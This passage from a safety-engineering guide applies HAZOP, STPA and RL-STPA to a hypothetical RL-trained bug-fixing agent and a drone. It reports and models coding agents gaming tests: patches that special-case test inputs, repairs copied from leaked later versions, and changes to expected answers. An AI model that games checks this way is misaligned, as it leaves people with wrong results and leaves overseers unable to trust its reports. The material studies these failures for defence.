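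Some shortcuts require developers to state their intent more fully. Developers often build practice tasks by copying a public project and resetting it to a date before a fault was repaired. *Coding or Cheating?* investigates agents that recover the real repair from this copy instead of working it out. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training Xiaomi's MiMo model, calls this "solution leakage" and describes it as a recurring problem in repair tasks. In one case, the agent downloaded a later version of a file, which contained the repair.

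If the team writes the intent as "the fault is gone", copying a repair does not count as a deviation, because a copied repair does remove the fault. To make copying a deviation, the team would have to write "the agent works out the repair from the ticket and the code". *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that tests can check whether a patch passes but not whether the agent produced it by legitimate means. The payroll company built its practice tasks from public code, but nobody has published repairs for its own program. An agent that learned to look up answers would therefore be of little use on that program, and it might search the internet from a workspace that contains customer records.

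### How training comes to favour the worse patch

Suppose the agent can either attempt a genuine repair, which passes the tests with probability 0.5, or write a patch designed only to satisfy the tests, which passes with probability 0.9. A genuine repair that passes is worth 1 to the company, and everything else is worth 0.

If the agent attempts a genuine repair in a share *p* of its sessions, then:

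- average reward = 0.5*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*) = 0.9 − 0.4*p*
- average value to the company = 0.5*p*

The reward is highest when *p* is 0, and at that point the value is also 0. Training that raises the average reward therefore lowers *p*.

A simple form of training shows how fast this could happen. The developers keep the sessions that passed, train the model to imitate them, and repeat. If the model reproduces exactly the mixture it imitates, each round multiplies the ratio of genuine repairs to test-only patches by 0.5/0.9, or 5/9. The table starts with 99 genuine attempts for each test-only patch.

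| Rounds of training | Genuine attempts | Sessions that pass | Sessions that remove the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 47% | 71% | 24% |
| 16 | 1% | 90% | less than 1% |

Developers who watched only the pass rate would see steady improvement.

Real training is less simple than this example, but the example shows two conditions that a team can check. First, the agent must write a test-only patch at least occasionally. If it had written none at the start, their share would have stayed at zero, because training cannot strengthen a behaviour that never occurs.

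The other is that the patch must pass more often than the genuine repair. Suppose the developers add hidden tests that catch a share *c* of the test-only patches and never reject a correct repair. The patch now passes with probability 0.9(1 − *c*), which falls below 0.5 once *c* exceeds 4/9, or about 44 per cent. On a harder task, where a genuine repair passes only one time in ten, the hidden tests would have to catch more than 8/9, or about 89 per cent. Tests good enough for the average task can therefore still leave training favouring the test-only patch on the hardest tasks, so the team should review those first.

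### Checking real practice tasks

A developer can apply the "other than" question to each practice task by trying to pass its tests with a wrong patch. Rajan (2026) did this for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repair problems, in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, received the fault report, the tests and the beginning of the correct repair, and wrote up to three patches per task intended to pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran the patches and compared the behaviour of those that passed with the correct repair's.

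In 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4 per cent), the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the correct repair. One of these patches applied some security settings only to the exact file names that the test used. With a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure averaged 57.8 per cent over three runs, so a low figure may only reflect a weak attacker. A patch can also behave differently without being wrong, and the difference appeared on an input described in the fault report in only 4 of the original 11 tasks.

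The comparison with the correct repair was necessary because, when Rajan did not show Claude Sonnet 5.5 the correct repair, 31 per cent of its passing "wrong" patches were that repair. If a fault is small, fixing it may be the shortest way to pass the tests.

Rajan also examined sessions that developers had used to train a coding agent, SWE-agent-LM-32B. The developers had kept each session because its patch passed the tests, the selection rule in the worked example. In 19.4 per cent of the 873 sessions, the patch gave a different answer from the correct repair on a case described in the fault report. A language model judged 60 of the 873 patches (6.9 per cent) to be wrong repairs, and a second model's review put the figure between 6.4 and 10.5 per cent. No person labelled any of them. One wrong repair checked for the random numbers that the test used and looked up the expected answers in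 a table.

Wrong patches get into training data, but this does not show that they take over as they do in the worked example. Rajan makes no claim about the effect on training. He cites an experiment on short programming exercises in which leaky tests changed the results on new problems by only 0.20 points. The effect probably depends on how often the model finds the shortcut and how long training continues.

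Adding tests can also make the problem worse. A language model wrote tests to block the wrong patches, and 61.9 per cent of those tests failed on the correct repair. The guideword "no" would lead a HAZOP team to this fault, in which the program gives no reward for a genuine repair. In the worked example, such tests would lower the genuine repair's 0.5 as well as the test-only patch's 0.9, and could leave the test-only patch further ahead. The payroll company should therefore run every new test on a known good repair before using it in the reward.

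### Two aims with the same score

Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the reward is right in every practice task. Suppose the company has locked the tests and removed every shortcut it can find. It wants the agent to make the program pay people correctly. An agent that instead aimed to make the program agree with the test would make the same repairs during training, because the company threw out every practice task with a faulty test.

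Let the two aims lead to different rewards in a fraction *e* of the practice tasks, with every reward between 0 and 1. In the other tasks the rewards are equal, so:

difference in average reward = (1 − *e*) × 0 + *e* × (average difference where they differ) ≤ *e*

For the bug-fixing agent, *e* is 0, so the two aims earn the same average reward. Training scores cannot distinguish them, however many tasks of the same kind the company adds. The difference will show in use when a test is out of date, because an agent with the second aim will break a correct tax calculation to pass the test.

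A small *e* may not help much. If one practice task in 200 contained a faulty test, the average scores could differ by at most half a percentage point. But two equally good agents that each pass half of 1,000 tasks on average will typically differ by about two points by chance. The difference due to faulty tests could be obvious if the developers scored the affected tasks separately, but they would already need to suspect that those tasks matter.

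In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a formal version of this argument. They call a practice situation *distinguishing* if pursuing the wrong goal there can lose the agent a substantial amount of the true reward. Because training never finds exactly the best policy, they assume that it stops within some tolerance of the best average score. If the share of distinguishing situations is no larger than the tolerance, a policy that fully pursues the wrong goal can still count as a success. The theorem shows that this can happen but does not establish how likely it is.

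Their experiments suggest how large the share may need to be. A simulated mouse searched mazes for cheese that was usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse kept heading for that corner in new mazes unless at least about 10 per cent of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In another game, where the cheese was usually on a dish, about 1 per cent was enough. These thresholds differ too much to give a general safe percentage, and the mazes were far simpler than a software project.

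### Asking which other aims would have earned the reward

The HAZOP guide word "other than" is of little use for finding these aims, because the score does not deviate from its intent in any practice task. A better prompt is "Which other aims would the same feedback have rewarded?" To answer it, the team needs a written record of what stayed the same in every practice task and a description of the conditions in which the agent will be used. The guide word "part of" is also useful, because applying it to the practice tasks suggests that they cover only some of the situations the agent will meet.

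For the bug-fixing agent, the team might begin with these rows:

| Same in every practice task | Another aim that fits | Case that separates the aims | Consequence in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failing test was right | Make the program agree with the test | The test is out of date | The agent breaks a correct calculation (L1) |
| A published repair existed | Find the published repair | The code is private | The agent searches outside the workspace (L2) |
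| The data were public | Use any data within reach | The test database holds customer records | The agent copies personal data into its notes (L2) |
| Nobody read the change | Repair the fault in any form that passes | An engineer has to maintain the code | Engineers cannot follow the repair (L4) |

The third column is the most useful because each entry describes a practice task or test the company can build. The prompt shows only that the training scores could not have ruled out these aims, not that the agent has any of them.

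If the company adds the separating cases to training, it has to change their reward. If it puts the tasks with faulty tests back and keeps the old reward, the agent will earn 1 for breaking a correct program and 0 for leaving it alone, so training will favour the wrong aim. The company has to write a different reward for those tasks, such as 1 for reporting that the test is wrong. Shah and colleagues make a related distinction between giving good oversight and working out which tasks need it, and the company has to do both for the faulty tests.

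A HAZOP node is a part or flow that somebody designed and that the team can examine, so the team can say what it contains and what would cause it to change. The practice tasks and the scores can be nodes because the developers choose them and can inspect them. The model's aim does not work as a node, because nobody designed it and the team sees only behaviour, which fits many aims equally well. If the team entered the aim with the design intent "repair faults", the guideword "other than" would give "the model aims at something other than repairing faults". This deviation is possible, but the team could not say what the model aims at instead or what would cause the change.

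Unlike a HAZOP worksheet, the list of rival aims has no natural end. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts describe a ticket, such as whether the test is right and whether the code is private, which gives 1,024 combinations. If the practice tasks cover 1,000 of these and the agent can behave in two ways in each of the other 24, about 16.8 million (2²⁴) rules fit the training perfectly. Only one of them matches the company's intent everywhere. Most of the others are too odd for training to produce, but nobody can reliably tell which ones a network is likely to learn. A real ticket also differs from a practice task in far more than ten ways.

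Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a method that does not require anyone to name the rival aims one by one. It uses *regret*, the gap between the reward the agent received in a situation and the most it could have received there. A second program searches for situations with high regret and gives the agent more practice in them. A mouse that goes to the corner and ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so it gets more of those mazes. In the corner game, this corrected the mouse's behaviour when only 1 per cent of the original mazes had the cheese away from the corner.

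When none of the original mazes did, the method worked only if the second program could move the cheese when it altered a maze. The method also needs the reward to be correct in the rare situations, and it would not be in the payroll company's faulty-test tasks. So the method reduces the work of listing rival aims, but someone still has to decide what can vary in the practice situations.

### RL-STPA: testing a trained drone

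The prompts so far need a training plan but no trained agent. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) starts with a trained agent and uses experiments to look for hazards before deployment. It takes this approach because a neural network turns observations directly into actions, so analysts cannot divide it into separate controllers for navigation, steering and landing.

Analysts divide the mission into *subtasks* and test the agent on one at a time, although developers train it on the whole task. They choose the subtasks by looking at the phases of the mission, grouping situations in which the network responds similarly, and asking experts. For each subtask, they list the unsafe control actions in the usual way.

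The analysts then look for loss scenarios by disturbing the agent, a method the paper calls perturbation testing. They vary conditions such as sensor noise, delays, wind and fog step by step across a range, with more runs in the regions that seem most critical. This coverage-guided testing lets them show which combinations they have tried. They use the results to limit where the agent may operate, or to change the reward and the training conditions, and then repeat the cycle.

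The demonstration uses a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. The drone must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and set the package down within 0.5 metres of its target. Senczyszyn and colleagues trained it for 20 million time steps and split the mission into takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. Their published results cover only obstacle avoidance, in which the drone starts on one side of a tree and must reach a target on the other.

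| Wind speed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the drone succeeded in 90 per cent of runs. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most of the failures to avoidance movements that were too strong or too weak. They conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those it was originally trained in, with winds up to 4.5 metres per second.

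That conclusion seems too generous. The tests in calm air and at 9 metres per second had only 20 runs each. A drone that fails 14 per cent of the time would still succeed in all 20 runs about 5 per cent of the time, and the observed 55 per cent success rate could reflect a true rate of about 34 to 74 per cent. In calm air, the drone also came closer than 0.25 metres to the tree, which the paper itself lists as a hazard, but those runs counted as successes because the drone hit nothing.

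Senczyszyn and colleagues used the hazards to revise the training, adding 3 million time steps at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. The paper leaves the results for future work. In slides from an earlier talk, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025) report that adding wind to training raised the success rate from 55 to 95 per cent, but they do not give the number of runs. The slides also state that the drone kept the minimum distance in calm air, which contradicts the paper.

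*Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider procedure that includes RL-STPA and applies it to drone landing. Developers write requirements, build the simulation, set the reward and safety requirements, train the agent, evaluate it, compare it with other candidates, and integrate it into the full system. In the drone landing study, failure rates for agents without suitable training rose by up to 60 per cent when the researchers combined realistic disturbances.

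*STPA-RL* (Chang, Kwon and Kwon, 2024) has a very similar name but does the reverse, using reinforcement learning to help analysts carry out STPA on an ordinary system, the sliding doors on a railway platform. An agent operates a simulation of the doors, earning reward for safe commands and losing it for unsafe ones, and the program records each path that ends in a hazard. Because the analysts supply the hazards and unsafe commands at the start, the search mainly finds new routes to hazards they have already named.

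### Wrong aims or fragile behaviour?

RL-STPA mostly found fragile behaviour in the drone. The drone was trying to get past the tree, but strong wind made it less able to. A drone with the wrong goal might instead fly smoothly around the tree and deliver the package to the wrong place.

The flights that came too close to the tree in calm air are more interesting, because nothing disturbed the drone and it reached its target, yet it broke a written requirement on the way. Senczyszyn and colleagues responded by changing the reward, which suggests that the original reward did too little to discourage flying near the tree. This is at least close to reward exploitation. They found it by comparing the drone's path with the required minimum distance, and it would not have shown up in the success rate alone.

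Perturbation testing could reveal that the drone has learned the wrong goal if a disturbance made that goal and the intended one require different behavior. The conditions that Senczyszyn and colleagues list were probably not designed to do this. They make it harder for the drone to see or to carry out its task, but they do not move the target. For example, if every target in training had been beside a clearing, the drone might have learned to fly to clearings. Testing it with a target under dense trees would reveal this, but adding wind would not.

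The company would face the same limitation if it tried RL-STPA on the bug-fixing agent. Testing the agent with a slow test runner, a badly written ticket or a missing file would show how easily it fails. To learn what the agent is trying to achieve, the company could give it 50 tickets in which the program is right and the test is wrong. The developers should record what the agent does in each, because they couldn't tell from a failure count alone whether it got confused or competently rewrote a correct tax calculation. If it rewrites the calculation in most of them, more practice on ordinary tickets will not help.

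## Deciding which findings to keep when none has occurred

The payroll company's HAZOP produced 120 candidate deviations, and the agent is too new for anyone to know how often any of them happens. The team therefore needs a basis other than frequency for deciding which to study and which to drop.

### How each method treats likelihood

STPA teams keep an unsafe command in the table if it leads to a hazard in any context, however unlikely, because their definition of a hazard already assumes worst-case conditions in the environment. The payroll team left one cell without an unsafe action only because it found no path to a hazard.

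Leveson and Thomas argue that analysts can calculate probabilities only for events that occur randomly, and that software and people do not behave randomly. Even for hardware, an estimate can be badly wrong. One aircraft battery manufacturer expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. At the manufacturer's rate, two events in two weeks would be expected only in a fleet of about 60,000 aircraft flying day and night.

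HAZOP teams screen deviations, usually without numbers. In the flow chart in BSI's 2001 standard, the team asks "Is deviation credible?" after applying each guideword. If not, the team moves on without looking for causes or consequences. BSI doesn't define "credible", but it does say that a safeguard is no reason to leave a hazard off the list.

What-if teams rely on judgement and may mark each risk as high, medium or low. This is quick, but a later reader cannot tell whether the team had a good reason for a "low" rating or chose it only because nobody present had seen the event happen.

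### What "credible" means

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules for nuclear fuel plants also cover every "credible" event without defining the word, leaving the definition to the operator. The NRC staff's 2005 draft guidance, *Qualitative Criteria for Evaluation of Likelihood*, includes two acceptable definitions of "not credible" that use no numbers. One covers deviations that would take many unlikely human actions or errors for which nobody has a motive. The other covers deviations that are impossible or extremely unlikely, given a convincing argument from physical laws. Definitions of likelihood must also be clear enough for different reviewers to reach the same result.

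These definitions exclude few findings about the bug-fixing agent. A human programmer would rarely have a motive to change a test's expected answer and then report success on a program that still pays people wrongly. Training can give the agent the equivalent of a motive, because those actions earned the full reward. Physical laws rule out little in software, but a company can impose limits that are nearly as firm. For example, a computer with no network connection cannot send records over the internet.

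Using numbers does not settle the meaning of "credible" either. *Credible NCS Accident Sequences* (Hill, 2019) describes a poll in which British specialists in preventing accidental nuclear chain reactions ranked eight terms, including "unlikely", "incredible" and "impossible", from most to least probable. "Not credible" received votes for every position from second to eighth. The specialists also drafted a paper on definitions but reached no consensus. The figures ranged from less than 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million a year and varied between sites.

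Many HAZOP teams also exclude "double jeopardy", in which two independent causes are present at once. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, accepts that two simultaneous independent failures are very rare, perhaps 1 in 10,000 a year. But one failure can go unnoticed for months before the other happens, and supposedly independent failures may share a cause. Aircraft used to have several engines fail on the same flight because one mechanic had serviced them all on the same day and repeated a mistake. The bug-fixing agent could also repeat a mistake, since the same model works on every ticket.

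NOPSEMA's *Hazard identification* (2022), guidance from Australia's offshore petroleum regulator, warns against excluding hazards from consideration simply because they are unlikely. People often judge a hazard unlikely because they assume the existing controls work very well, but controls deteriorate or turn out to be weaker than expected. In some major accidents, the operators had dismissed the combination of causes as "non-credible". NOPSEMA therefore wants operators to document every decision to exclude a hazard so that others can follow the reasoning. The Irish safety regulator HSA checks that operators have given clear criteria for excluding accident scenarios.

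### Four questions that need no frequencies

The payroll company can build its own screening procedure from these rules. For each deviation that makes sense and is not a duplicate, the team answers four questions:

1. Does a limit that someone has verified block the causal path?
2. Which capability and access does the deviation need, and when did someone last measure them?
3. Does another entry cover it, with equal or worse consequences?
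4. Could a cheap test settle it?

A limit counts as verified only if someone has tried to get past it and recorded the result. The agent should not be able to release a change by itself, and the security engineer can check this by trying to release one from inside a workspace. The what-if team believed that the workspace contained no password for the live database, but this remains unverified because nobody has searched the code and its history.

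Access and capability need separate answers because they change in different ways. The company decides what the agent can reach, but retraining can add a capability without anyone intending it. NRC staff make a similar distinction between the assumptions behind a likelihood estimate. Some, such as gravity, hold without any upkeep, while others, such as a maximum quantity of material, hold only if the plant keeps to them. The plant may also need to reconsider an estimate when something changes outside, such as a new railway line next to the site.

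One entry covers another only if the same remedy works for both. Blocking all outside connections from the workspace stops a package from sending out the whole customer database and also stops the model from uploading a single record, so the team can handle the upload under the database entry. If the team later chooses a remedy that doesn't stop the upload, such as checking packages before installation, the upload needs its own entry again.

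A simple test takes a day or two of work, and the team can say beforehand which result would count as a failure. For example, to find out whether the model copies personal data into its notes, an engineer can add an invented employee to the test database and search the notes for the name a week later.

The answers lead to one of four dispositions.

| Disposition | When the team may choose it | What the team records |
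|---|---|---|
| Designed out | A change to the system removes the path at a reasonable cost | The change, and who will check that it works |
| Tested | A test could settle the matter | The result that would count as a failure |
| Monitored | A measurable sign appears before the loss | The sign, the threshold and who acts on it |
| Set aside | A verified limit blocks the path, the agent lacks the capability or access, or another entry covers the deviation | The reason, its date and the condition for reopening the entry |

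Some entries may fit none of these, such as a leak that the team cannot test for, that gives no warning and has no easy remedy. If the loss would be severe, the company should remove the access that makes it possible, even if the agent becomes less useful.

An entry that the team sets aside stays in the worksheet. BSI notes that a team that records only the problems it found may repeat work in a later study. If an entry involves a severe loss, the team should monitor a verified limit instead of setting the entry aside, because the company's safety then depends on that limit continuing to work.

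### From 120 rows to 50

In the constructed example, the team sorts the worksheet as follows.

| Result | Rows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless | 40 | A ticket arrives in reverse |
| Duplicate | 30 | "Less" and "part of" both suggest that the test results are incomplete |
| Designed out | 12 | The model installs a package from the internet |
| Tested | 20 | The notes contain employees' names and pay |
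| Monitored | 10 | A change alters forty files |
| Set aside | 8 | The commands change no files |

Removing the meaningless and duplicate rows leaves 50, but the team can make mistakes even in this step. Two guidewords may lead to the same deviation through different causes. For example, test results may be incomplete because the model ran only a selection of the tests or because the test runner crashed halfway, and these causes need different remedies. The team should therefore merge the deviations but keep both causes. BSI recommends cross-references between such rows.

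The 20 tests would take the most time. At two days each, they would occupy one engineer for eight working weeks, so the team has to decide which to run first.

Eight entries were set aside, four of them because of a verified limit. For example, an agent that changes no files wastes at most two hours because the orchestrator then ends the session. Three were set aside because of another entry, and one because of what the model cannot do.

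### A plan in the notes file

Suppose the team screened this entry in March 2025.

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Node, property and guideword | Notes, content, other than |
| Deviation | The notes carry a plan instead of facts, and the model continues one large job from ticket to ticket |
| Cause | The model starts to reorganise the tax code and leaves itself instructions for finishing |
| Consequence | Each change is small enough to pass review, but together they produce code that engineers cannot follow (L4), and the half-finished version may calculate pay wrongly (L1) |
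| Verified limit | None; each session ends after two hours, but the notes remain |
| Access | The model can already write notes and edit any file |
| Capability | The model would have to carry through a job that takes an engineer about eight hours |
| Covered by another entry | No; the entry on forty files concerns a single large change |
| Cheap test | No; the company would first have to build a day-long job with a known correct result |
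| Reason for setting aside | "The agent cannot sustain a task of several hours" |
| Reopen | When a published estimate for any model passes four hours, when the company changes the model or the notes file, or in March 2026 at the latest |

The reason came from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. METR defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The company had not measured its own model and assumed it would do no better.

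This reason was weaker than it looked, because METR's figure is for a whole task. A model with a one-hour horizon might still finish an eight-hour job if its notes divided the work into short pieces, as the deviation describes. The team should have asked whether the notes could extend the horizon. It could also have removed the problem with little effort by showing the notes to the reviewer. Deleting old notes would not have been enough, since the model could copy its plan into a new one.

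### How the reason expired

In late 2025, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 passed the four-hour threshold, reaching 4 hours 49 minutes according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. By May 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, twice the length of the job in the worksheet. A team that had kept the sentence without its date would still have been treating it as true.

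The increase from 1 hour to 16 is four doublings in about 15 months, or roughly one every four months. If *h* is the measured horizon, *H* is the length that the entry needs and *T* is the doubling time, then:

time until the reason expires = *T* × log₂(*H*/*h*)

If *h* is one hour, *H* is eight hours and *T* is four months, the reason holds for a year. The four-hour threshold would be reached after two doublings, or eight months, so an annual review would come too late.

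The measurements are less exact than this calculation. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, and attributes the wide range to the model having solved some of METR's hardest tasks. The newsletter fasterplease, in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, reports a similar warning from METR about the result for Mythos Preview.

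Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that success half the time is not evidence of reliable performance. The Decoder reports a horizon of only 27 minutes at 80 per cent success for Claude Opus 4.5. The shorter horizon matters to a company deciding whether to rely on a model, but a hazard may require only an occasional success. If the success rate keeps falling at the same pace as task length increases on a logarithmic scale, Claude Opus 4.5 would complete one in five tasks that take about 50 hours. METR has too few tasks of that length to confirm this, but the team should consider low as well as high success rates when screening findings.

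Time horizons are much shorter on ordinary work than on METR's tasks. Naam's November 2026 essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80 per cent horizon at about 9 minutes for work inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards. On METR's tasks, the essay shows an 80 per cent horizon of 4 hours for Mythos Preview. The payroll company's code may be as untidy as the work inside those companies, so the original reason might still hold there. The newer figures are grounds for reopening the entry and building the day-long test, but they do not show that the agent would carry out such a plan.

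The pace of improvement may also change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on a METR review, published in November 2026, of Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, a reason the company expected to hold for one year would hold for six months.

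### What each kind of mistake costs

The company can work out roughly how cautious to be without estimating any frequency. Suppose a test takes 16 hours of an engineer's time, and the error it might prevent would give 40,000 people the wrong pay. Correcting the payslips at five minutes each would take about 3,300 hours, so the test is worth running if it has more than about a 1 in 200 chance of preventing the error. The team then only has to judge whether it is confident that the chance is lower than that. The threshold would fall further if the company also counted the harm to employees who could not pay their rent.

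Keeping too many findings is also a problem, because an engineer who spends eight weeks on tests of little value is not looking for other hazards. Hill notes that British regulatory guidance recognises that treating too many events as credible can lead to grossly disproportionate costs and make other safety hazards worse.

The two mistakes also differ in how soon people notice them. A pointless test shows up on someone's timesheet within days, but a wrongly dropped row may go unnoticed until people receive the wrong pay. A team that learns only from visible mistakes will therefore tend to drop too many rows. To counter this, a second person could screen a sample of the dropped rows without seeing the team's reasons, and the team could reopen any that person would have kept.

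### Three views on what to drop

Some analysts would keep every deviation that nobody can rule out. If a new kind of system has had no incidents, that may only mean that few people have used it or looked closely. NOPSEMA warns that a hazard may be missing from earlier studies because someone screened it out on a wrong assumption. Keeping a deviation on file takes almost no effort, and a team that deletes one may never think of it again.

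But somebody has to act on what the team keeps. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, listed 1,159 hazards for a simple program that recommends walking trails. They merged these into 50 and designed controls for three. A long list can also give false confidence. The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, assessed about 1,300 hazards. After a 2006 accident in which 14 people died, an independent review found problems that, according to Hill, included the number of hazards and the failure to involve operations staff in identifying them. A team that had to keep everything would also never finish its list of rival aims.

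Others would keep a deviation only if someone can describe a plausible series of steps from cause to loss. This test does not require a past incident, and it makes disagreements easier to settle because people can check each step. Reward exploitation and goal misgeneralization would both pass, because the team can already trace each from training to wrong pay.

But mechanism screening can discard a real hazard because nobody yet understands its mechanism. Before the coin experiments, a game designer might have called it implausible that an agent rewarded only for coins would run past one. The payroll company's four questions mostly screen for mechanisms, so they share this weakness. The team can reduce it by dropping an entry only when they can name what blocks the path, and keeping the entry when they simply cannot think of a cause.

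A third group would attach probabilities to findings. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. Assessors trace paths from features of an AI system to harm in society and rate likelihood and severity in broad bands, for example one for each power of ten. They record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate, and a workbook combines the results into a report card.

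The argument for this is that people who drop an entry have already judged it improbable. If they write down "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year", colleagues can challenge the figure and later evidence can correct it. Bands also let a company compare a common nuisance with a rare disaster, which it cannot do with a list of mechanisms. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system may fail in new ways and that its behaviour may change over time, so assessors cannot simply combine the failure rates of its parts. They do not claim that the estimates come from failure records.

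Combining bands can still produce large errors. In the index method in NRC's *NUREG-1520*, analysts give each event in an accident sequence a score that stands for an approximate power of ten, then add the scores. A total of −5 or lower counts as "highly unlikely". Suppose the payroll team scores a faulty change at −1, the tests missing it at −2 and the reviewer missing it at −2, for a total of −5. If the reviewer approves whatever passes the tests, the reviewer adds no protection and the total should be −3, which means the accident is a hundred times more likely than the team estimated. The company could reasonably use rough bands to decide which of its 20 tests to run first, because a wrong band would only delay a test. But if it used them to drop entries, the same mistake could remove a hazard that nobody would look at again.

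## How much these methods find: evidence from comparisons

After screening, the payroll company still had 50 HAZOP deviations to deal with. Without a full list of the agent's hazards, nobody can say whether these are most of them or a small part. Researchers measuring how well a method works also lack a full list, so they compare one incomplete list with another.

### What researchers can compare a study with

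The simplest comparison is between two analyses of the same system, done by different teams or with different methods. If their lists of hazards differ a lot, at least one list is incomplete. If the lists agree, both may be nearly complete or both may have the same gaps.

Researchers can also compare a team's findings with a list that experts drew up earlier, as Guiochet did for the walking frame, or with the records of a system already in use. This comparison shows which known hazards the team missed, but not those that the experts missed too.

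Later accidents are hard to use as a check on these methods, though they seem the most convincing one. If a HAZOP team identifies a hazard and the company removes it, no accident follows, so accident records contain few of the method's successes. Someone who knows how an accident happened can also read that cause into a vague HAZOP row such as "high level". For example, the investigators who used a HAZOP to find the cause in Crawley's salt-water tank case already knew that a tank had collapsed. A fairer test would give the original drawings to analysts who had never heard of the accident.

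### Two workshops at one clinic

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared SWIFT with healthcare failure mode and effects analysis (HFMEA) at a London service where pharmacists monitor patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. HFMEA is a version of FMEA for hospitals in which the team also rates each failure for likelihood and severity. A different group used each method. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, and both worked on the same day with the same facilitators and the same diagram of the clinic's tasks.

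| | SWIFT group | HFMEA group |
|---|---|---|
| Length of session | 2 hours | 6 hours, including lunch |
| Risks listed | 61 | 72 |
| Also on the other group's list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly on the other group's list | 11 | 14 |
| Not on the other group's list | 33 | 42 |

The numbers of matches differ because one group sometimes split a risk that the other had written as a single entry.

Many of the unmatched risks were serious. The HFMEA group gave 12 risks its highest rating and marked them for further analysis. The SWIFT group fully matched none of these and partly matched five. One of the seven it missed was recording the wrong dose.

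This does not show that HFMEA is the better method. The HFMEA group had almost three times as long and listed about 13 risks an hour, against the SWIFT group's 30, although it also spent time on ratings. Each method had only one group, so the differences may come from the people. Potts and colleagues cite an earlier test in which two groups applied ordinary FMEA to the same process and few risks appeared on both lists. Two SWIFT groups might have differed as much as the SWIFT and HFMEA groups did.

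The comparison with the clinic's own records is more informative. Investigations of past incidents had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a key problem, but both groups largely missed it. Although the clinic takes blood, neither group mentioned hygiene or needle handling. Neither mentioned that a patient's paper and electronic records might disagree. The HFMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it did not fit the step-by-step structure, and never added it to the final list.

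Potts and colleagues blame much of this on the diagram, which covered only work under the service's direct control. The payroll company's boundary could have a similar effect. Its study starts when a ticket arrives, so the team is unlikely to ask how many customers never notice a fault.

### Three methods and 21 students

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with FMEA and fault trees at the University of Stuttgart. They divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. This limits how much a strong group or an easy system could favour one method. The students had two hours of training before each task and two hours to do it. They listed software safety requirements,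 such as what the software must do when an input is missing, rather than hazards.

| | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of all requirements listed | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Average share of all types of requirement | 30% | 60% | 70% |
| Average time | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner report statistically significant differences in effectiveness and time. They conclude that STPA seems to be effective but takes inexperienced analysts longer.

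In the first row, "recall" is the number of requirements from one method divided by the total from all three. The word usually means the proportion of everything there is to find. The three unrounded averages add up to exactly 1, so the total probably counts shared requirements more than once. If it counted each requirement once, any overlap between the lists would push the sum above 1, and it seems unlikely that the lists had nothing in common. The figure therefore measures how many requirements the students wrote with each method relative to the others, and a method that scores well may still have missed many requirements.

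Time accounts for part of STPA's lead. The students produced about 36 per cent more with STPA than with FMEA, but they also took about 23 per cent longer, so they produced roughly 10 per cent more per minute. They produced about 45 per cent more per minute with STPA than with fault trees, but a fault tree starts from a hazard that someone has already named, so it was never meant to produce a broad list.

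The experiment also produced only nine lists, three for each method, because each group handed in one common list per task. This is reasonable evidence that beginners can find more with STPA in an afternoon, but experienced analysts might get different results. Newer techniques also do not always perform better. In *A controlled experiment on component fault trees*, 18 people from industry and universities used both a newer form of fault tree and the standard one on aviation tasks, and there was no significant difference in the number of correct solutions.

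### Does STPA cover everything that older methods find?

Leveson and Thomas claim in their handbook that, in every evaluation, analysts using STPA found everything that analysts using older methods found, and more. A single hazard that only a HAZOP or FMEA team found would disprove this claim.

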